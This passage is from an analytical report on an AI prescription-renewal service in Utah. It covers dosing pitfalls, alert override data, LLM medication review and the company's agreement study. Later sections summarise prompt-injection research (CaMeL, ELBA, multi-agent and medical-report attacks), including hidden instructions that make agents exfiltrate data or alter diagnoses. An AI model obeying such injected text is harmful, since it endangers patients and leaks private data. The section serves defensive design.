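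| Preventing another clot | 2.5 mg twice a day | Begins after at least 6 months of treatment |
| Hip replacement | 2.5 mg twice a day | 35 days |
| Knee replacement | 2.5 mg twice a day | 12 days |

A patient who photographs the bottle from her first week of treatment for a clot will show the system a dose of 10 mg twice a day. That dose was right for the first week, but renewing it for 30 days would give her an overdose every day. A patient who has had a knee replacement should not normally need a renewal.

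The right dose can also depend on drugs that aren't on the list. For patients who take 5 or 10 mg of apixaban twice a day, the label recommends halving the dose if they also take certain drugs, such as the antifungal itraconazole. It recommends that patients already on 2.5 mg avoid the combination.

Refusing every doubtful renewal would not be safe either. Stopping apixaban too early increases the risk of clots, according to the most prominent warning on its label. If the system rejects a request and the patient waits three weeks for an appointment, she may have a stroke that the rejected dose would have prevented. A physician therefore needs to review a doubtful request before the patient's tablets run out.

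A busy doctor might well repeat the same outdated dose too. The error could last until a clinician next reviews the treatment. The state has proposed twice-yearly visits for apixaban, so a patient who turned 80 the day after a visit could take too high a dose for about six months.

Letting the AI correct the dose might shorten that time, but it would also let it make new mistakes. Utah's arrangement, in which only a physician changes the dose, is probably safer, provided the system can recognise when a physician is needed. There is reason to doubt that it can. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Department of Commerce accepts that whether a long-term treatment is still right at its current dose depends on recent changes in the patient's health, and that neither one query of the prescription history nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures those changes.

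### Did the state exclude drugs that need monitoring?

The same memorandum claims that the list excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring", but the memorandum also proposes laboratory conditions for several drugs on the list. The table compares the claim with the original list.

| Test or assessment | Drugs on the original list | Treatment in the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Current laboratory results | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Proposed condition for releasing a refill |
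| Blood salts, kidney function and blood sugar | Chlorthalidone | Proposed condition, within 30 days of the first refill |
| Risks to blood sugar, bones and adrenal glands | Prednisone in long-term use | Proposed assessment, with regular physician visits |
| Creatinine | Metformin and some blood-pressure drugs | Useful for deciding on a renewal |
| Liver enzymes | Five statins, including simvastatin | Useful for deciding on a renewal |
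| Thyroid function | Levothyroxine and thyroid extract | Useful for deciding on a renewal; no drug named |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against the claim, and the last three are weaker. A useful test may not be necessary at every renewal, and doctors differ on how often to repeat some tests. The agreement also has the AI ask patients whether they have completed "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", which would have little purpose if no drug on the list needed any.

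The claim is easier to defend if it covers only drugs that doctors can hardly prescribe safely without frequent tests. These include warfarin, an older drug against clots, and lithium, for bipolar disorder. Leaving both off the list does remove a serious risk. Levothyroxine, a replacement thyroid hormone, is difficult even for this narrower claim, because doctors use a blood test to set the dose and repeat it from time to time.

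The state seems to have excluded the drugs that need the most intensive monitoring, but not all drugs that need routine monitoring. Its proposed conditions would partly address this. Apixaban, for example, would be allowed only for a patient whose current laboratory results are on file, and the system would need those results to apply the rule.

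## How well dose and interaction checks work in practice

For years, hospitals have used software with rules that adjust for age, weight and blood tests, as the rule for apixaban does. More than 2,000 hospitals have tested how well this software works, and their results give some idea of what a renewal service could expect if it used such checks alongside its drug list.

### How the software checks an order

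The rules usually come from a specialist company, which sells them as a medication knowledge base, meaning a database of facts about drugs together with the logic for using them. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, tested one such product, Medi-Span. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares several things with the patient's record:

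- the new drug with each drug she already takes, to find interactions and duplicates
- the drug and its close relatives with her recorded allergies
- the dose with the recommended limits
- the drug with her diagnoses, age and sex, and with any pregnancy or breastfeeding
- the route, such as a tablet or an injection, with the routes that are safe for that drug.

Some hospital systems also compare orders with laboratory results, for example to find a dose that is too high for someone with weak kidneys. If the software finds a problem, it may block the order or show an alert that the doctor can override. In the simvastatin example, the software should find the new diltiazem prescription and warn about the combination, even if the patient forgets to mention the diltiazem.

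Dose and interaction checks are deterministic, but two hospitals with the same product can get different results because each chooses its own settings. A hospital can hide interactions below a certain severity, set how far a dose must exceed the recommended one before an alert appears, and switch off duplicate warnings for whole classes of drugs. The checks also depend on the data in the patient's record. Medi-Span includes warnings about drugs that can harm a fetus, but they can't appear if the record doesn't show that the patient is pregnant, and Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date.

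### Tests with invented patients

The Leapfrog Group, an American patient-safety organisation, tests these systems as part of a yearly survey. A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its live system, with diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records how the system responds. Some of the orders are dangerous, and experts took almost all of these from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the system correctly flags or blocks. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital that reports too many alerts on them.

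Average scores rose slowly, from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020), which analysed the results of 2,314 hospitals. In 2018, hospitals averaged 85.6% on basic checks, such as those for allergies and interactions, but only 46.1% on advanced checks, which involve laboratory results, diagnoses or age.

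Co and colleagues investigated how much of the shortfall came from the product itself. They tested Medi-Span with every alert switched on and without any hospital's adjustments, then compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used it in 2018.

| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span with every alert on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
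| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| All types | 94% | 65.7% |

Medi-Span flagged all of the orders that could have killed the patient, but the hospitals flagged only 81.2% of them on average. The worst result in the table was for drugs that are risky for older people. Many hospitals had probably switched these alerts off. Missing data can't explain the result, since hospitals know how old their patients are.

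The 94% figure is somewhat generous to the product. Two employees of the company that sells it co-wrote the paper, which left out two kinds of laboratory check because the company could not test them. A hospital that switched on every alert would also give its doctors far more warnings. Still, the gap between 94% and 65.7% is large, and local settings are the most likely cause, because the choice of electronic record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals.

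Newer results are better on average but still uneven. Co and colleagues put recent scores at about 75%. They also cite results from 2024 for two hospital groups, each of which used the same record system and knowledge base throughout. The 17 hospitals in one group scored between 69% and 93%, while the 16 in the other scored between 26% and 89%. So when a company says its renewal system uses a well-known interaction database, we still know little about what the system will catch.

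Pass rates can make the software sound more reliable than it is. According to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the standard if doctors enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through such a system and the system flags at least 60% of common, serious errors. A hospital can therefore pass even if its system misses 40% of these errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* reports that about 88% of hospitals met the standard, up from 65.6% in 2018. However, 65.6% is also the average score that Classen and colleagues found for 2018, so someone may have confused the two measures.

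It is harder to show that a better score means fewer injuries. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score. Co and colleagues describe the same result as a 43% relative reduction. If that reduction applied again at each step, a hospital that went from 60% to 80% would keep only

*0.57^4 ≈ 11%*

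of its preventable injuries. That seems too good to be true, and hospitals with high scores probably take more care in other ways as well. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, concludes that software for adjusting doses to kidney function may prevent prescribing errors, but that nobody has shown that it helps patients live longer.

### Why doctors override most alerts

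An alert can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it, and doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. For dose alerts, the range was 82% to 96.8%.

High rates are what we should expect when dangerous orders are rare. If a share *p* of orders is dangerous, the software catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then the share of alerts that are real is

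*ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]*.

Suppose 1% of renewals contain a dangerous interaction, and the software catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the safe renewals. Out of 1,000 renewals, it flags nine dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, and misses one dangerous one. Only about 8% of the alerts are correct. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 92% of the time, but would approve the nine dangerous renewals that the software had caught.

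*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports more than 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million drug orders at two Saudi hospitals. For inpatients, the systems produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Doctors overrode 95% of all alerts, and more than a third of the overrides had no recorded reason.

An overridden alert has still worked if the doctor follows its advice. At another Saudi hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, as Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The doctors' two most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%).

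Researchers have therefore asked reviewers to judge whether overrides were appropriate. In the review of 23 studies, the results varied too much for an average to mean much. Reviewers judged 43.9% to 88.8% of dose alert overrides appropriate, compared with 27% to 87.5% for kidney function alerts and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Some of this variation must come from the alerts themselves, since more overrides will be appropriate when a system warns about trivial interactions.

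*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied American primary care, which is closer to the setting of a prescription renewal. The practices had already removed many unimportant interaction warnings, and between 2009 and 2011 their doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 496 in all, and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm, including a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases), serotonin syndrome, which is a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system (34 cases), and heart damage (26 cases).

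If the same share of all overrides in those practices was inappropriate, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of the alerts. That figure is probably too high, because the sample came from the clinicians with the highest override rates. The study measured risk, so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

A renewal system without a doctor at the screen needs another way to handle alerts. If it sent every alert to a physician, physicians might have to review more than a third of renewals, based on the Saudi hospitals' rate of 38 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for outpatients. That would defeat much of the purpose of automation, and the physicians might soon approve flagged renewals without much thought. The company could instead raise the threshold for an alert, as many hospitals do, and accept that the system will miss more problems. Or it could let the AI decide which alerts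 to override, but then somebody would need to measure how often it was right.

To prevent some errors, hospitals make a bad order impossible to enter instead of warning the doctor about it. For example, vincristine, a cancer drug, is deadly if injected into the fluid around the spine, so some hospitals' systems only offer it for injection or infusion into a vein. Doctors get fewer alerts and can't override the limit. This works well for rules without exceptions. It would work for the five-day limit on ketorolac tablets, but not for blocking the many drugs that doctors sometimes combine with apixaban on purpose.

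### Language models as checkers

A language model might be better at telling important interactions from trivial ones, because it can read the doctor's notes as well as the list of drugs. For instance, the notes might show that a cardiologist chose a risky combination deliberately.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea without an attacker. They wrote 40 hospital cases from 16 specialties and planted 91 problems in them, such as wrong doses, interactions and drugs unsuitable for the patient. An expert panel judged that 29 of the problems could cause serious harm. The cases were difficult, with a median of 13 drug orders each. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done best of the five models in an earlier round.

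| Reviewer | Problems found | Share of reported problems that were real | Serious problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% | about 44% |
| Pharmacist with the model | 61% | 57% | 66% |

The first two figures for the model come from that earlier round. At those rates, it would find about 46 of the 91 problems and raise about 86 false alarms, roughly two per patient. False alarms would probably make up an even larger share of its alerts in routine renewals, because most renewals contain no problems, while these cases averaged more than two per patient.

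The pharmacists found more problems with the model than without it, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38) and could easily have arisen by chance. With six pharmacists, the study could have detected only a very large effect. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a 2026 paper, seems to describe the same study, but it calls the reviewers physicians and the increase in detection rate significant. The error about significance may lead readers to think the benefit of working with a model is established.

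The dosing result is the most relevant to renewals and the least encouraging. Pharmacists working alone found 52% of the dosing problems, but only 43% with the model's help. Ong and colleagues note that the model was trained on general text, which may not have included current dosing guidelines, and that recommended doses vary between countries and hospitals. They also cite a study in which wrong predictions from an AI made radiologists less accurate. A pharmacist who doubts a dose may accept it if the model does not flag it. That would be a serious problem for any system in which a physician approves renewals after reading an AI's summary.

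Ong and colleagues also had the models retrieve relevant documents before answering. This helped the weaker models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 49% of the problems with the documents and 51% without them. The researchers suggest that a model may give muddled advice when a document contradicts what it learned in training.

Anthropic has since replaced this model several times, and a current model may well find more problems. The study did not compare the model with conventional software, because hospitals configure theirs so differently. The hospitals in Leapfrog's test caught about 80% of excessive doses, but this doesn't show that ordinary software is better than a model, because the two tests used different cases. There is little reason to use a model for rules that a programmer can write down, such as the maximum dose of simvastatin with diltiazem. A model is more likely to be useful for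 reading free text and passing what it finds to a physician.

### Protocols and questionnaires

In some clinics, pharmacists or nurses renew prescriptions under a written protocol. A physician decides in advance which drugs they may renew, which tests must be recent and which answers require a referral. Doctronic's system also relies on a protocol from physicians, so these pharmacists and nurses may be its closest human counterpart. A nurse can also call the patient's doctor when something seems odd. A good trial would randomly assign similar patients to the AI or to a nurse with the same protocol, then compare errors and patient outcomes.

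In the early 2000s, an online service called KwikMed had a contract with Utah to provide drugs for erectile dysfunction, according to Maclean's' *The surprising truth about DIY medicine*. These drugs, such as sildenafil, conflict with nitroglycerin and other nitrates. *Safety of Prescribing PDE-5 Inhibitors via e-Medicine vs Traditional Medicine* (Munger, Stoddard and colleagues, 2008) compared the records of 500 online clients with those of patients who saw a doctor in person, using 1,000 records in all from 2001 to 2005.

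The online service did at least as well. Pacific Standard's *Firm Support for Online Prescriptions* quotes the researchers' conclusion that it "outperformed the traditional system in most of the safety variables tested". The number of inappropriate prescriptions was about the same in both groups. This is decent evidence that a patient doesn't always need to see a doctor in person to get a suitable prescription. One possible reason is that an online form can include the same questions for every patient, while a hurried doctor may forget to ask about nitrates.

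But a study of records cannot detect a false answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 men who apply online take nitrates, and two of them don't say so, because they forgot or because they want the drug. Both records will show a patient who takes no nitrates, so a reviewer would count both prescriptions as appropriate. A doctor's records have the same problem if a patient lies in person, though a doctor who knows the patient may already have the nitrate on file.

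Side effects can reveal some of the errors that records don't show. In *Evaluating the Quality of Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Virtual Care*, Broffman, Barnes and colleagues used 10,000 patient records from a commercial online service for erectile dysfunction to compare patients who received care without a live conversation with patients who had one. The first group reported slightly fewer side effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that care without a live conversation may not be less safe in some circumstances. Their measure depends on patients reporting their side effects, so it may miss people who ended up in hospital and never told the company.

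Prescriptions for erectile dysfunction are also unusually easy to check with a form, because the service prescribes a few similar drugs and a handful of questions covers the main dangers. Doctronic's list is far longer, and the right questions differ from one drug to the next. Even an honest patient may not know her creatinine level or why her doctor chose a lower dose. Doctronic has one advantage over a simple form because it checks the prescription history. A man who fails to mention his nitroglycerin would probably still have it on record. The system could then catch the interaction, provided it checks nitroglycerin against the erectile dysfunction drug and doesn't let his answer overrule the record.

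### Doctronic's 99.2% agreement

Doctronic's main published evidence for its medical judgement is *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), a study by its own researchers. It covered 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first described the problem to Doctronic's AI, which wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. The patient then had a video visit with a clinician, who wrote a second note. The two treatment plans agreed in 496 cases (99.2%), and the main diagnoses agreed in 405 (81%). All the authors, including both of Doctronic's chief executives, own shares in the company.

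Two features of the study make high agreement likely. First, the clinicians received the AI's note before they saw the patient. In one published example, a woman had a sore throat, and the AI thought a virus was the most likely cause. The clinician instead diagnosed a streptococcal infection, partly because the woman's daughter had one. Under "Plan", the clinician wrote only that they had gone over the plan from the AI's intake note with the patient, and the study counted the two plans as matching.

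Second, another language model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0, decided whether the plans matched, and its instructions were lenient. It was told to accept two plans if they took a similar overall approach, even if they named different drugs of the same type, such as ibuprofen and naproxen. The instructions explicitly allowed plans to differ in "specific medications, dosages, or techniques". An AI plan with twice the clinician's dose could therefore have counted as consistent, so the 99.2% figure provides almost no information about doses.

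Another study shows how much the definition of agreement matters. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that a different AI and the physicians at the Cedars-Sinai medical centre in Los Angeles agreed in only 56.8% of 461 urgent-care visits. That study counted agreement only when the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all matched exactly, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*. This AI was not necessarily worse than Doctronic's. Hayat and colleagues note that experts rated its recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases, compared with 67.1% for the physicians.

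Agreement would not prove safety even with a strict judge, because the clinician may be wrong too. Let *u* be the share of clinicians' plans that are unsafe, and suppose that matching plans are always equally safe. If the AI and the clinicians disagree in 0.8% of cases, the AI's share of unsafe plans must lie between

*u − 0.8%* and *u + 0.8%*.

If 5% of the clinicians' plans were unsafe, between 4.2% and 5.8% of the AI's plans would be unsafe. The study did not follow the patients afterwards, so it cannot provide a value for *u*. The assumption that matching plans are equally safe also does not hold here, because the judge could count two different doses as a match.

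Disagreement between the AI and the clinician can also be a good sign. In another published example, a woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI wanted urine tests, blood tests and a scan, while the clinician advised ibuprofen and watching for symptoms. The judge marked the plans as inconsistent, which lowered the agreement rate, but the physician who reviewed the case preferred the AI's note.

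That physician reviewed 97 cases in which the judge had found that the main diagnoses differed, and preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. The physician thought the diagnoses were actually the same in 36 cases, and the other 17 had no clear answer. This result is more informative than the agreement rate, and it favours Doctronic. However, it is one person's opinion, and the physician could tell which notes the AI had written. The company's article about the study, Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025), claims that the evaluators did not know which notes came from which source, but the paper says that hiding this from the physician was impractical.

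Hayat and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". But Doctronic presents the 99.2% on its website under the heading "Accurate Answers" and adds, "We don't just aim for accuracy, we measure it."

The visits also had little in common with renewals. The most frequent complaints included sinus infections, influenza and bronchitis, and half the patients were under 40. High blood pressure was the AI's main diagnosis in about nine of the 500 visits. Urgent care usually involves working out what is wrong and what might help, and there may be several good answers, while a renewal system has to notice when a drug or dose that someone has already chosen is no longer right. The 91% agreement in Utah's first five months is lower, but it comes from actual renewals, so it is better evidence about the renewal system.

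## Tests of systems that enforce rules outside the model

Agreement with physicians shows how a model handles ordinary cases, but not what it will do once somebody has misled it. Some designers therefore assume this will eventually happen and limit what the model can do when it does. The model talks to the patient and collects facts, while separate code stores the permissions and allows or blocks each action. Unlike a classifier, this code does not estimate whether a message is an attack.

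*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes software that translates an agent's written instructions into formal rules. The rules are outside the model's input, so an attacker can't change them by manipulating the model. If the software that applies the rules fails, it blocks the action by default.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested whether an attacker could make an agent email confidential data to an outsider. The attack succeeded in all five trials when the only protection was an instruction in the prompt. It failed in all five with either of two sets of coded rules, and the agent still completed its harmless email task. Five trials would be far too few to measure a model's behaviour, but the coded rules are deterministic, so repeating this attack would add little. Testing attacks that the rule writers had not anticipated would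 be more useful.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Much of the later work builds on CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

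1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: get the email, find the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, gets the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns Bob's address. It cannot call any tools, and the interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
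4. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the email it came from.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule that people wrote in advance. If the address is on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

The email might contain a hidden instruction to forward all the user's messages to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the email, so its program has no forwarding step. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 without the labels, and he accepts that it had this weakness. In CaMeL, the label lets the interpreter stop the message or ask the user.

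In a renewal, the interpreter could label a dose as coming from an uploaded scan. A rule could then require every dose in an order to come from the pharmacy record, however convincing the scan looks.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, the public test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The security is provable in that it follows from the design if the interpreter works correctly and the rules are right. This does not guarantee that the content of every completed task is correct.

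Separating the two models guarantees less than the full system does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the separation fixes which actions can run and in what order, but false content can still change the inputs to those actions and the conditions that select between them. For example, a plan might renew a drug if a clinic's letter reports normal kidney function, and otherwise ask a clinician. A forged letter can get the drug renewed even though it can't add a step to the plan.

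The labels have gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such systems, shows that CaMeL can miss the influence of code that did not run. An outsider may also learn something private from whether a rule blocked an action. These gaps mostly threaten confidentiality, but the first also matters to a programmer who relies on the labels to keep untrusted text from influencing a dose.

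### Checking the plan and connecting several agents

CaMeL applies its rules one action at a time, as the program runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then tests the map against rules about order. A renewal service could require that

*on every path, the interaction check comes before the order*.

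If some path breaks the rule, the software gives the model that path as an example of what to fix. It can also test whether a plan ensures that something eventually happens, such as a clinician deciding every case the system passes on. Passing this test shows only that the plan includes a step for the decision, so a clinician could still leave the case unopened for a month. The method also treats repeated steps cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

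Companies increasingly connect several agents, and protecting each one separately is not enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second summarises the results and a third sends the summary to a colleague. They put a malicious instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it as data, but the second pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy is to send data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read.

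Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. They never succeeded with the separate channel. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models and was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the test, and that stronger, adapted attacks might succeed.

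The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so the 21.6-point drop came from separating planning from reading.

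### What stricter rules cost

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system designed to recover some of this usefulness. An ELBA agent may read untrusted data and then decide what to do next, but its permissions shrink according to what it has read. The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL on the part of AgentDojo that simulates a workplace chat service, using four models from 2026.

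Both systems resisted all the standard attacks, even with their data rules switched off. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case for ELBA by forcing any agent that read an attacker's text to follow it. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| System and attack | Attack success, rules off | Attack success, rules on | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
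| CaMeL, standard attack | 0% | 0% | 53–78% | 22–29% |
| ELBA, standard attack | 0% | 0% | 74–89% | 41–50% |
| ELBA, forced to obey the attacker | 16–42% | 0% | 67–76% | 40–48% |

The forced attack shows the benefit of the rules. From the standard attack alone, an operator would conclude that they stop many tasks from being completed without adding protection. The forced attack is also the more relevant test for anyone who has seen adapted attacks defeat most published defences, because it assumes that the attacker already controls the model.

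CaMeL scored much lower in this test than its overall 77%. The test covered only one of AgentDojo's four simulated settings and used different models and rules. The researchers were also comparing CaMeL with their own system.

Losses this large also affect security, because people switch off protections that get in their way. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports that developers may disable protection altogether when its rules are too narrow. The CaMeL researchers, whom Willison quotes, acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and that users who must keep approving actions may get tired and approve everything.

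A renewal service should lose less, because every renewal follows the same steps. Its programmers can write the plan once instead of having a model generate a new one for each patient. This prediction is based on the design, and nobody has published a test of it on renewals.

### A medical report generator under attack

The closest medical test so far is *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, June 2026). It compared two designs of an application that writes reports on hospital patients, including some with suspected Covid-19. In the original design, a single agent had every tool and all the data, and the application assembled its prompts from data that a user could alter. The more secure design assembled the prompts on the server and divided the work among four agents, each with only the data and tools it needed. Code blocked any tool that was not on an agent's list, and a filter screened each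 request for signs of injection.

Kearns used invented patients and five small, cheap models. The tests included 800 reports produced without attacks and 500 attacks. Attacks that altered the request on its way to the server succeeded 59% of the time against the original design, and the new design left nothing for them to alter. Instructions hidden in stored X-ray records succeeded 31% of the time against the original design and 10% against the new one. Instructions in the patient's notes succeeded 42% of the time against the original and 25% against the new one.

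The new design worked very well against some goals and hardly at all against others.

| Attacker's goal | Attacks on each design | Success, original design | Success, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40% | 0% |
| Make an agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, using X-ray records | 50 | 48% | 20% |
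| Change the diagnosis, using the patient's notes | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed what the agent's report said about Covid-19. The new design had removed something attackers needed to misuse a tool, but they could still change a diagnosis using only the agent's normal ability to write a report. Two of the attacks looked like a physician's note giving a probability of Covid-19, and they succeeded against every model in both designs. A wrong dose in a prescription would be the same kind of failure if the model wrote the dose.

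Unlike the systems above, the new design was also more useful. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler job. Reports took longer, by 5 to 72 seconds depending on the model and the type of report. The cost rose by at most 20% for four of the models, but by 51% for the fifth on Covid-19 reports.

The original design was unusually weak, so the same changes might help a better-built application less. Kearns also tested all the changes together. The filter accounts for at most six of the 43 attacks that stopped working, and the tool lists for another six, but the study can't show what stopped the other 31. Kearns alone wrote the attacks and judged the results, ran each attack once per model and design, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes. Kearns didn't adapt any of the attacks to the finished defences.

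The study did not test the remedy Kearns proposes for the altered diagnoses. The application would copy the result of the X-ray analysis straight into the report after the model had finished writing, so nothing the model read could change it. Software would then flag any sentence in the report that contradicted the result.

### An invented renewal service

A renewal service can treat the dose in the same way. In an invented example, the model chats with a patient and helps her choose one of her existing prescriptions. The model's request can include the prescription number, but it has no field for a drug or a dose. The code takes both from the pharmacy record and runs six checks.

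| Check | Reason to send the case to a clinician |
|---|---|
| Allowed product | The drug or its form is not on the list |
| Maximum dose | The dose is too high for her age, test results or other drugs |
| Interactions | The database shows a serious interaction that no doctor has approved |
| Laboratory dates | A required result is missing or too old |
| Matching records | The pharmacy and the clinic have different doses |
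| Safety questions | An answer is worrying or missing |

Each check returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown". With the same brackets as in the apixaban rule, the condition for sending an order is

*send = [c₁ = pass] × [c₂ = pass] × … × [c₆ = pass]*.

A single "unknown" makes the product zero, and the case goes to a clinician. Utah's published documents do not show whether Doctronic's system works like this.

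Suppose the patient who takes 20 mg of lisinopril pastes in a fake announcement that the standard dose is now 40 mg, much as Mindgard's researchers did with OxyContin. The model may accept the claim and even tell her that 40 mg is fine, but the order will still be for 20 mg because nothing in the chat can change the dose. A forged label or a hidden line in an uploaded document fails for the same reason. The design also prevents accidental errors, since a model that misreads "two a day" has nowhere to enter the wrong number.

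The checks would also catch several of the earlier examples. The simvastatin patient who has just started diltiazem would go to a clinician, and so would the woman on apixaban who has just turned 80, if her weight and a recent creatinine result are on file.

Patients would pay for this with delays. If each check wrongly diverted 5% of safe requests, independently of the others, the share that needed a clinician would be

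*1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%*.

The code still can't protect a patient who follows the model's advice with tablets she already has.

### What the code cannot check

Some of the facts come only from the patient, and a label can show that an answer came from her but not whether it is true. Suppose she has felt faint whenever she stands up, but answers "no" to the question about dizziness because she is afraid of losing her prescription. The code records "no", and the check passes. The model could cause the same error if she honestly answers "only when I get up" and it records that as a "no". The service can prevent this second error by having her press a button instead of letting the model interpret her words.

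An incomplete record is harder to notice than an empty field. If her creatinine result is missing, the code finds no date and returns "unknown". But if the record doesn't yet show a new antibiotic that conflicts with her simvastatin, the drug list looks normal and the interaction check passes.

The rule itself may also be wrong. If a programmer entered the British limit for simvastatin with diltiazem instead of the American one, the service would approve doses that are too high by American standards, even if patients answered honestly and their records were complete. But one test order for an invented patient would reveal the mistake, and one correction would fix it for everybody. A language model that gets the limit wrong only occasionally is harder to test and fix.

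Finally, a clinician can override a correct check because of a misleading summary. Suppose the code stops the simvastatin order, and the model writes a summary for the reviewing physician: "Stable on 40 mg for years, no muscle pain, cardiologist aware." The cardiologist may not know about the simvastatin, and the model may have based that claim on the patient's guess. If the physician trusts the summary and approves the order, the patient gets the dose that the code had stopped.

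### How well people catch an AI's errors

Experiments give good reason to worry about that physician. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

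The researchers had invented the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. But a rarer error could be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct renewals has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment in which 223 health professionals did much better with correct AI advice than with no advice, but worse with incorrect advice. It also reports that explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* mentions a randomised trial in which physicians relied too heavily on a language model even when it was wrong. In the pharmacist study described earlier, reviewers also found fewer of the dosing errors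 with a model's help than alone.

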